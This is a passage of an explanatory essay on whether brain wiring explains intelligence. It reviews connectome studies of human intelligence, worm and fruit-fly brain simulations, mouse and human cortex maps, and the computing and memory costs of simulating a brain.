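In the preprint *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) did this for 38,824 people aged 26 to 84 in three British groups. They divided each brain into 85 regions and kept the 818 connections between them that appeared consistently in all three groups. They calculated each person's g score from 5 to 13 tests, depending on the group.

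The team measured three properties of each connection. The number of streamlines roughly indicates its size. Fractional anisotropy measures how strongly water tends to move in one direction, and is higher where fibres are well organised. Mean diffusivity measures how freely water moves overall, and tends to be lower in healthy tissue. The table shows the associations between g and measures of the whole network, adjusted for age, sex and scanner.

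| Property of the connections | Link with g: middle value | Link with g: range | Correlation with brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of streamlines | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Fractional anisotropy | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.30 | weaker than 0.10 |
| Mean diffusivity | −0.08 | −0.22 to −0.01 | weaker than 0.10 |

A value of 0.18 means that someone one standard deviation above average on the measure would score 0.18 standard deviations higher on g, or 2.7 IQ points. The largest effects, at about 0.3, are similar in size to the link between brain volume and g.

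Buchanan and colleagues left 18,642 people out of the main analysis to test whether its results would predict their scores. Predictions based on the number of streamlines in all 818 connections correlated with g at about 0.26, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The other two properties accounted for less, about 3% for mean diffusivity and 2% for fractional anisotropy. The people left out came from the UK Biobank, as did most of those in the main analysis, so the test shows that the result wasn't a fluke of one sample but not that it would hold everywhere.

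Most of the link with the number of streamlines doesn't survive correction for brain size. Larger brains have more streamlines. When the researchers divided the number of streamlines by the volume of the regions they joined, the average effect for a region fell from 0.10 to 0.03. A rough calculation suggests the same. If streamline number correlates with brain volume at 0.80, and volume correlates with g at about 0.3, then volume alone would produce a link of

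0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24

between streamlines and g, even if the streamlines did nothing. That is more than the middle value of 0.18 that the researchers found.

For fractional anisotropy, the same calculation gives at most 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, so brain size could explain only a small part of the link between anisotropy and g. The same is probably true of mean diffusivity. These two links are weaker than the one for streamlines, but they are better evidence that something besides size matters.

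Correcting for brain size may also remove a real effect of wiring. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that larger brains might do better because they have more long-range connections. If so, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts the effect of those connections. The scans can't show whether this is right or whether volume helps in another way and larger brains merely have more streamlines.

The two properties that don't depend on size measure wiring only indirectly. They reflect how well organised and insulated the fibres are, but give little information about which neurons connect to which, so two brains with the same wiring diagram could differ in both. The properties' links with g also grew stronger with age, as one would expect if part of the effect came from deteriorating fibres lowering some people's scores. That part would help explain how brains decline, but not why one healthy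 young person reasons better than another.

Buchanan and colleagues found significant links to intelligence across the brain, for 73% to 85% of regions and 40% to 53% of connections. An influential theory had attributed differences in intelligence mainly to frontal, parietal and temporal regions. Each connection contributed very little, with an average effect of 0.03 to 0.05. The most important connections often differed between the three groups, so the study is better evidence that many connections matter than of which ones do.

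The regions whose connections were most strongly linked to g also tended to be those where a thicker or larger cortex went with higher scores. The match was closest for cortical volume. Because size and connections are both linked to g in many of the same regions, their effects are even harder to separate.

The UK Biobank's tests were short, and people took them unsupervised on a touchscreen. Better tests show stronger links between intelligence and brain volume, and they might do the same for wiring.

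### How connections and activity line up

The wiring view is about firing as well as connections, but a map of fibre bundles shows only the connections. Popp, Thiele and colleagues (2025), in *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies*, used scans of 764 people to study how closely connections and brain activity correspond. They recorded activity at rest and during seven tasks with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen. Two regions have a functional connection if their activity tends to rise and fall together.

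The researchers used the fibre bundles to estimate how easily each of 358 regions could communicate with every other region. They did this under several assumptions about how signals travel, for example, that they take the shortest route or that they spread out along every route at once. They then checked how well these estimates matched the functional connections. A close match means that a region's activity mostly follows its physical connections.

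The average match across the whole brain correlated with general intelligence (g) in only one of the eight conditions, a task with emotional faces. The pattern across regions was more informative. For each region, the researchers used a statistical model to choose the assumptions about signalling whose match correlated most closely with g. They fitted the model on part of a group of 532 people and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual g was 0.18 at rest and 0.25 during a memory task. It was 0.07 during a task that involved only moving fingers, toes and tongue, which could have been chance. Combining all seven tasks gave a correlation of 0.27, or 7% of the variation in g.

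It makes sense that hard mental tasks are more revealing than moving one's toes, since a useful pathway might be inactive until a problem requires it. But 7% is close to the 6% that brain volume predicts. For the whole-brain averages, Popp and colleagues controlled for age, gender, handedness and movement in the scanner, but not for brain size. Until someone shows how much of the prediction remains after accounting for volume, one can't simply add the two percentages.

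### Dendrites in people with higher scores

In 2018, Erhan Genç and colleagues reported that people with higher scores on a reasoning test tended to have sparser and less branched dendrites in their cortex, the opposite of what we would expect if more connections were always better. They scanned the cortex of 259 people with diffusion MRI and used a mathematical model to estimate how much of the tissue consists of nerve-cell branches and how widely those branches spread. They found the same pattern in a second group of about 500 people.

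Genç and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, since a brain with fewer unnecessary connections might solve a problem with less activity and less noise. This fits the older neural efficiency hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent people use less of their brains' capacity on a given task. However, Popp and colleagues point out that later research found that whether they do depends on the person's sex, the type and difficulty of the task, and the part of the brain.

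Genç's team inferred the density of branches in healthy brains from how water moves, without seeing the dendrites themselves. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues, also in 2018, looked directly at neurons in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and found that patients with higher IQs had larger and more complex dendrites. The two results may be compatible, since a piece of cortex could hold fewer but larger cells, but nobody has measured both in the same people. Goriounova's patients had illnesses serious enough to need brain surgery, and their tissue came from only one part of the brain.

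### Weighing size against wiring

Neither brain size nor wiring, as far as researchers can measure it, explains much of the difference in intelligence between people. Brain volume predicts 6% to 11% of the variation. The fibre bundles predict about 7% at best, and much of that overlaps with what volume predicts. Brain size is therefore relevant to intelligence, but too weakly to infer a person's intelligence from the weight of their brain.

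The similar percentages don't mean that size and wiring matter equally, because researchers can measure volume far more accurately than wiring. Each measurement in a typical diffusion scan covers a cube of tissue 2 millimetres on a side, or 8 cubic millimetres. At the density of the surgical fragment that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, that much cortex would hold

8 × 16,000 = 128,000 neurons

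8 × 150 million = 1.2 billion synapses.

The connectome maps are coarser still. Buchanan and colleagues divided the brain into 85 regions, 68 of them in the cortex. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, so an average cortical region contains about 235 million. The maps represent everything that joins two regions as a single connection. If every neuron in a region swapped its synapses with its neighbours, the person might lose many abilities, but the map could look the same.

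Weak links between scans and test scores are therefore little evidence against the wiring view, which is mostly about connections between individual neurons. They are also little evidence for it, because the unexplained 90% or so of the variation in scores could come from fine wiring, chemistry, neuron number, or people's knowledge and schooling, and some of it is error in the tests.

Even a complete explanation of why people differ in intelligence might not explain what makes the human brain intelligent, because a trait can correlate with intelligence only if it varies between people. Nearly everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs hardly helps predict who will win a marathon, even though nobody could run one without lungs. Healthy human brains similarly share most of their basic layout, such as the pathways that carry signals from the eyes to the cortex and the general arrangement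 of the language regions. If all human brains were wired identically, wiring would explain none of the variation in IQ, but scrambling it would still destroy every ability a person had.

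## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce what a brain does

Scrambling a brain's connections would destroy its abilities, so wiring is necessary for what a brain does, but it may not be sufficient. Neuroscientists can test whether it is by building a computer model from a connectome, giving it the signals an animal would receive, and checking whether it responds as the animal does. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 study of the roundworm's connections, describes knowing the wiring as "likely necessary" for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not enough.

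A model can produce the same outputs as a brain through a different mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that only has to match the outputs a simulation rather than an emulation. They also rate models on several scales, including how accurate the connections are, what share of the neurons the model includes, whether connections can change, and whether it includes neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how neurons respond to other signals. None of the models they rated scores highly on every scale.

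### The roundworm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate from a wiring diagram. The worm is about a millimetre long, and its 302 neurons make roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections and 2,000 connections to muscle. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced fibres with coloured pens on printed microscope images. A home computer now has more than enough power and memory to run a model of that wiring. If a wiring diagram and enough computing power were sufficient, someone would have built a convincing virtual worm long ago.

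Existing models do much less than a real worm, which follows smells and temperatures, learns which odours go with food, and sleeps. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals travel only from its neurons to its body, so nothing the body touches affects the neurons. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, sends signals in both directions, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical. But it includes only 136 neurons, and its designers adjusted the properties of the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, so even this one behaviour didn't come from the wiring diagram alone.

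Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested directly how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They activated one neuron at a time and recorded which others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

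For comparison, they simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used the genes active in each neuron to infer whether the connection excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. But the simulation predicted the size of each response less accurately than assuming the same average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons had no measurable effect on each other, while some pairs with hardly any path between them responded strongly.

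The simulation might have failed only because the assumed connection strengths were wrong. So Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor.

One reason is that worm neurons also signal without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any neuron with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, several of these responses shrank or disappeared. The wiring diagram also predicted activity slightly better in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some of them within a second.

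The experiment was limited because the worms were immobilised and the genetic changes had made them sluggish. The simulation also needed assumptions about timing that could be wrong, though the results for RID don't depend on the simulation. The worm may be an unusually hard test for the view that wiring is enough, because most of its neurons probably don't spike and drifting molecules can cross a tiny animal quickly. Randi and colleagues point out that signals carried by these molecules might be slower or weaker in larger brains.

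### A spiking model of the fruit fly brain

The adult fruit fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm's entire body. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned a connectome of the fly's brain into a working model of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses.

Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rules. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. A spike from another neuron pushes the voltage up or down, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and the voltage then leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. A neuron's spikes excite or inhibit other neurons depending on its likely neurotransmitter, which software identifies from microscope images.

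The researchers took all the model's settings from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse, which they set to one value for the whole brain. At that value, a resting neuron fires if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. They chose this value so that signals from sugar-sensing neurons would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

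The exact connections mattered. Sugar signals made MN9 fire in every run of the model, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths. An earlier and much cruder fly model also depended on realistic wiring. Its activity was more stable and more varied than that of a version with random connections (Collins, 2019, *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*).

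Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies. In one experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of those caused it. Another 4 types caused movement, out of the 95 for which the model had predicted none. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

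This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the types had no effect. Always guessing "no movement" would have been correct for 92 of the 106, or 87%. The stronger evidence is that 10 of the 11 positive predictions were correct. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% held, or 84% excluding this experiment.

Some of the successful predictions were far from obvious. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, made food more attractive. The model predicted that these neurons would stop the fly from extending its proboscis to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, and both predictions proved right.

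In another case, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The likely reason, which the direct connections alone don't show, is that the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the same target.

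Every neuron in the model is silent until a signal arrives, so inhibiting a neuron that isn't firing does nothing. In a real brain, inhibiting an active neuron can release others from its control, and the model missed the effect of a neuron that probably works this way. It also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so Usnea probably depends on neuropeptides, which also made the worm hard to predict.

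The wiring diagram seems to work much better for flies than for worms, but the worm test was harder. Most of Shiu's predictions were yes-or-no answers about short routes from a sense organ to a movement, while Randi's team tried to predict the size of the response between every pair of neurons they tested. Shiu and colleagues concede that the exact firing rates in their model are unlikely to be right. Until someone measures signals throughout the fly's brain as Randi's team did in the worm, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the animals rather than the tests.

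### Training the missing numbers on a task

Shiu's model gives every neuron the same properties. Another approach is to treat the properties as unknown and search for values that make the circuit perform its function. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) does this for the parts of the fly's brain that detect movement.

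Their model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 64 types of neuron. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, and that synapses between the same two types have the same effect. This left 734 unknown numbers, which set how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of types. They played film clips to the model's simulated eye and adjusted these numbers, using the methods that train artificial neural networks, until the model could detect which way things were moving. They did not use any recordings of a fly's neurons.

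They trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. One test was to predict whether each type of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Experiments had established the answer for 32 types, and the median prediction of the ten versions was right for all of them. The versions also identified T4 and T5, the types of neuron that first respond to movement in a particular direction.

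Neither the wiring nor training on the task was enough by itself. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters did well on brightness but poorly on the direction of movement. Models trained on the task but given only which types of neuron connect, not the detailed pattern of connections, predicted activity badly.

The successful versions also reached different values for the unknown numbers, so the wiring and the task together don't determine a single solution. And the method needs a task to train on. People already knew that this part of the brain detects movement, but nobody could define the task so clearly for much of a human brain.

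An expert can sometimes infer a cell's likely function from its wiring without running a model. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that these cells help the fly recognise shapes. He presents this as a prediction for experiments to test.

### A fly brain in a simulated body

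In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Its brain is Shiu's model, and Shiu now works at Eon. Its body comes from NeuroMechFly, a simulation that researchers in Switzerland built from X-ray scans of a real fly.

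In the virtual fly described in Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), contact with food, or dust on the antennae, becomes an electric current in the matching sensory neurons. The signals spread through the model brain, and a few output neurons control the body. Two types steer, one sets the walking speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. Lappalainen's model supplies the signals for vision, though Eon's team says this part is still in development.

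The video makes the brain model look more capable than it is. A fly's leg movements depend on its nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and isn't in the connectome that Shiu used. The model brain can signal the body to turn or speed up, but something else has to coordinate the six legs. The brain model also has fixed connections, so it can't learn, and it has no neuromodulation beyond simple excitation and inhibition. These features put it at the "pure simulation" end of two of the scales used by Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

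When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported on the work, outsiders could not check the new part because Eon had published the code for the existing brain model but not the code that connects it to the body. Futurism gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which is the figure for the experiment with 106 types of neuron; the figure for all of Shiu's predictions is 91%. Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

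A newer connectome does include the nerve cord. It covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*. Programmers soon used it to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games such as Doom. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026), a neuroscientist who writes about AI, examined the game videos whose code he could find. He concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensing to movement, and wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. One video shows a fly slicing blocks in time to music, but its creator had trained the system so heavily on a single track that it failed on others and hardly used what the fly saw.

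A good performance in such a video is weak evidence about wiring, because a programmer can train the software that translates between the fly's neurons and the game. If that software is flexible enough, it can learn the game with almost any network in the middle. A useful check would be to scramble the connectome, retrain the software, and see whether the fly plays worse.

### Mouse and human cortex

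Researchers have mapped the wiring of small pieces of mammalian brain. The largest mouse map, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain's volume. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the team recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, which let them compare what a neuron responds to with where its connections go.

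Using these data, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. For example, two neurons are more likely to share a synapse if both respond to vertical edges. The pattern held even when the researchers compared neurons whose fibres passed equally near each other, so proximity alone doesn't explain it. It appeared within and between layers of the cortex, and between visual areas.

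This result is expected from Hebb's rule that neurons that fire together become better connected. But the map shows one moment, so we can't tell from it whether similar firing produced the connections or the connections produced similar firing. It does show that wiring and activity carry information about each other in a mammal's cortex. We still don't know from the map whether the wiring would reproduce a mouse's behaviour, because almost all the neurons that send signals to this piece of tissue, or receive signals from it, lie outside it.

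The human fragment that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped is the same size but makes up only about 0.00007% of a brain. By 2025, people had fully corrected the software's tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Imaging it took 326 days, according to Business Today. At the same rate of 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, images of a whole human brain would fill

1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 10⁶ = 1.4 × 10²¹ bytes,

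or 1.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a somewhat higher estimate of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The tissue came from surgery, so there are no recordings of its neurons at work to compare with the wiring.

Mapping is getting cheaper, though. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm diagram, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In the fly, the human labour needed per neuron fell from 11 hours in 2018 to 19 minutes a few years later. Larger maps are coming, and their usefulness will depend on what they leave out.

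### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows the strength of each connection only roughly. Two neurons with ten synapses between them probably affect each other more than two with five, but the effect also depends on the receptors at each synapse, which electron microscopes don't show. Some neurons release both exciting and inhibiting chemicals, so it can be unclear even whether a connection excites or inhibits. One worm neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour with a neurotransmitter but excites it with neuropeptides instead. Direct electrical connections are also easy to miss in the images, and Shiu's model had to leave them out.

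A wiring diagram also leaves out the properties of the neurons. Two cells of the same shape can have different membrane channels, so that one fires steadily and the other in bursts. The diagram doesn't show which neuromodulators are present at a given moment either. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and none of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them. Many maps also omit what glia do, although glia can influence how neurons fire. Since each map comes from dead tissue, it can't show how the connections would have changed with experience.

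Eve Marder and her colleagues showed how much such details matter in the cluster of about thirty neurons in the lobster's gut that Byrnes used as an example. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated the part of this cluster that produces one of the gut's rhythms. They reduced the circuit to three model cells with a fixed pattern of connections, then tried about 20 million combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties. About 450,000, or 2%, produced a rhythm that closely matched recordings from real lobsters.

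The matching versions had widely different settings, which suggests that a copy of a brain might work without having exactly the right value for every synapse. Evidence from real worms also suggests this. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both can crawl and feed.

But 98% of the simulated circuits failed to match the rhythm, even though all of them had the right connections. The exact share depends on which settings the researchers tried, but the wiring diagram alone didn't guarantee the rhythm. Similar rhythms under normal conditions can also hide differences between circuits. When Marder's group warmed crabs' circuits well beyond their usual temperature, rhythms that had looked alike broke down in different ways in different animals.

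The same wiring can also produce different rhythms. When researchers bathe the living circuit in one neuromodulator and then another, it speeds up, slows down or changes the order in which its neurons fire, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to another. These changes take minutes, which is too little time for the circuit to rewire itself. Neuromodulators in effect determine which existing connections matter at the moment. So a wiring diagram can show a range of things a circuit might do, but not which of them it is doing.

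A list of which neurons connect is therefore not enough to reproduce what a brain does. A model can also include synaptic strengths, channels and neuromodulators if someone measures them, so none of this shows that a brain needs living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues treat which details are necessary as a question for experiments. They suggest starting with small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything, and then removing details from a model until it stops working.

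### Adding recordings to the wiring

Recordings of neural activity might supply some of the information that a wiring diagram leaves out. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this in 2025 using a simulated network in place of a real brain. They gave a second network the same connections but different properties for each neuron, then trained it to copy the first.

When they trained the copy only to do the same task, its neurons often behaved quite differently from the original's. When they also trained it to match the activity of a small sample of the original's neurons, the rest of its neurons usually came to match as well. The number of neurons they had to record depended mainly on how many independent patterns there were in the network's activity, not on how many neurons it had.

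Neurons often act in groups. By one estimate, the activity of a local network with thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If that is right, recording a few dozen neurons might be enough to determine the numbers missing from that network's wiring diagram. A whole brain has many more patterns of activity, especially across everything the animal can do.

The method also assumes that the model includes every important kind of signal. This was true in the simulations because the copy followed the same equations as the original, but it may not be true for real nervous systems. Randi and colleagues had fitted the strengths of the worm's known connections to measurements from most pairs of neurons in its head, and the fitted model still performed poorly. Extra recordings can correct the numbers in a model but can't make up for a missing type of signal.

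Disturbing neurons may also be more useful than watching them. If two neurons always fire together, activating one can help show whether it drives the other or a third drives both, which a recording can't do. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes measuring these causal effects across the fly's brain, using the wiring diagram to choose which pairs to test. The brain's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of them have synapses, which leaves about 2 million to test. Testing only these pairs assumes that neurons without synapses between them have little direct effect on each other, which isn't true of the neuron RID in the worm.

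In the most direct comparison so far between wiring and measured activity, Randi's team also tried to predict which of a worm's neurons would be active together when nobody was stimulating them. The number of synapses between neurons predicted this poorly. A simulation that followed signals along every path in the diagram did better, though still not well. Predictions from the measured responses did best, because those responses reflect the true strengths of the connections and the signals that travel outside synapses.

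Models trained on neural activity without a wiring diagram need a lot of data. In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the connectome. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The rate at which the error fell as they added data suggests that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. A wiring diagram reduces the need for data by ruling out most of the possible connections. In Lappalainen's model, it left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million.

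So wiring and activity data together predict neurons' activity better than either does alone. Getting both from the same animal is difficult. Researchers can take as long as they like to map preserved tissue, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive, and light and electrodes reach only so far into a large brain. The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in late 2025.

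| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | all, in about ten animals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain | roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | about 1% |
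| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | tiny samples in patients |

Most of these recordings are also too slow to catch single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain maps of mammals to become feasible long before whole-brain recordings. They therefore suggest using small animals to learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, and then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody yet knows how well rules from a fly or a fish would apply to a person.

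The zebrafish larva may soon provide a better test. Its brain is transparent, and its neurons spike as ours do. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, about once a second, while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and changes in light. They are now mapping the wiring of the same fish. With both sets of data, they can check whether a model that includes the wiring predicts the fish's activity better than one trained only on the recordings. Even a perfect prediction of those two hours would not establish whether the model could learn as the fish does, because neither the map nor the recording shows how the fish's connections change with experience.

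## Whether parallel processing gives brains something computers lack

A brain's billions of connected neurons are all active at the same time, while many people picture a computer as doing one thing after another. Some people conclude that brains are intelligent because of this simultaneous activity, and that a machine working step by step could never match them, however fast.

### One processor can take turns

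A single processor can compute anything that many processors can compute together, if it has enough memory and time. Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, form a ring, and each fires if the one before it fired a moment ago. A has just fired, so B should fire next. A program that overwrites each neuron's state in turn would switch A off, then check A to decide whether B fires, and wrongly leave B silent. A program can avoid this error by keeping two lists. It reads the old states from the first list, writes the new states in the second, and swaps the lists after updating all three neurons. The result is the same as if the neurons had changed together.

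The same method works for 86 billion neurons. Real neurons don't change in step, but the program can use very short time steps, or keep a queue of spikes and process them in order of arrival. If n processors finish a job in T steps, one processor needs roughly n × T steps. So working in parallel saves time but doesn't make any new problem solvable. Integrated information theory implies that the physical difference between the parallel and serial machines could matter for consciousness, but both would give the same outputs.

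Modern computers also do a great deal in parallel. A V100 chip performs roughly 100,000 operations at every tick of its clock.

### What taking turns costs

The extra time can still decide what is feasible. Suppose one processor can update a billion synapses a second, and a program has to go through all of a brain's synapses for every millisecond of brain activity. With 10¹⁴ synapses, each millisecond takes

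10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. One second of thought would take more than three years. The processor would eventually work out how to dodge a ball, but far too late.

Brains need parallelism more than chips do because neurons are slow. If Cannell is right that recognising something takes at most about a hundred steps, the brain has to do a lot in each step. A circuit on a chip is much faster, so it can do the work of many neurons, one after another.

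If a tenth of a job consists of steps that each depend on the one before, even an unlimited number of processors can make it at most ten times faster. A human-scale simulation that Lu and colleagues ran on 14,012 graphics chips was still far slower than a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds, at firing rates from 7 to 30 spikes a second. The firing rate varied more than fourfold, but the slowest run took less than twice as long as the fastest, so much of the time probably went on work that doesn't depend on how often neurons fire.

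### Fetching the synaptic strengths

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic in neural networks, usually a graphics processor, or GPU. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it. Suppose engineers want to run a network with 10¹⁴ synapses in real time on chips like this, with each synapse's strength stored in one byte and each neuron firing once a second on average.

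| What the machine has to do | Amount | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Store every strength | 10¹⁴ bytes | 1,250 |
| Read every strength each millisecond | 10¹⁷ bytes a second | about 30,000 |
| Read a strength only when a spike arrives | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | about 30 |

An accelerator takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If a network ran on 1,250 accelerators, just enough to store the connection strengths, and read every strength for each millisecond of activity, it would run 24 times slower than a brain. But few neurons fire at any one moment (sparse firing), so reading only the strengths that a spike reaches cuts the reading a thousandfold. The same accelerators could then read about 40 times as fast as necessary, and the main limit would be how much they can store.

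The example leaves out two requirements. First, the program has to store where each synapse leads. At 36 bits per synapse, that adds 450 terabytes and raises the number of accelerators needed for storage to about 6,900.

Second, the chips have to send each other data on which neurons have fired. If every chip had to receive every spike, each would take in 86 billion messages of about five bytes every second. That is 430 gigabytes per second, but a V100 can exchange only about 300 with other chips. Engineers can avoid much of this traffic by putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip, because most of the brain's connections are short. In Lu's model, only about 29% of connections in the cortex and 13% in the cerebellum led to other regions.

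As Cannell argued, a brain also saves energy because its synaptic strengths never have to travel. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the cost of fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. Reading 10¹⁴ bytes would therefore take at least

(10¹⁴ ÷ 8) × 1,300 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 16,000 joules.

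Doing this once a second would take 16 to 33 kilowatts, about 800 to 1,600 times the brain's total power use. Doing it every millisecond would take 16 to 33 megawatts. These figures are for an older generation of chips. Using Cannell's estimate of 3,000 joules to go through all the strengths once, doing so once a second would take 3 kilowatts in the sparse case, still 150 times the brain's power use.

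### Processors have outgrown their memory

Moving data has become a bigger problem because processors have improved much faster than memory or the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues take their growth rates from *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which measured them over 20 years.

| Part of the machine | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
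| Peak processing speed | 3.0 times | about 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4 times | about 30 times |

Processing speed has therefore grown about 600 times as much as memory bandwidth. To run at full speed, a chip now has to use each number it fetches about 600 times as often as at the start of the period.

Gholami and colleagues showed the effect by running two small language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel processor. The models are about the same size and need about the same number of FLOPs for a text of a given length, but GPT-2 took much longer. BERT processes all the words at once, while GPT-2 produces them one at a time and has to fetch its weights again for each. Parallel processing helped BERT partly because each weight, once fetched, could be used for many words.

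Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) predicts that the links between chips will become the dominant constraint as models spread over more chips. Someone who follows only FLOP/s will therefore overestimate how quickly computers are catching up with brains at tasks that depend on moving data.

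### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to compare brains and computers by how fast they move information around. It used a measure from a standard supercomputer test, in which the machine explores a huge random network of points joined by links, or edges. The machine starts at one point, visits all its neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on. Its score is the number of traversed edges per second, or TEPS.

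A brain can't take this test, but a spike crossing a synapse resembles a message crossing an edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The best computer at the time, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, just inside the brain's range. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. She expected the cost to fall to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, based on what she called a "fairly wild guess" about prices.

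The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a message in the test, and that communication inside neurons doesn't matter. Each point in the test has about 32 links on average, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. But the test's random networks are probably harder to explore than a brain's, where most links are short.

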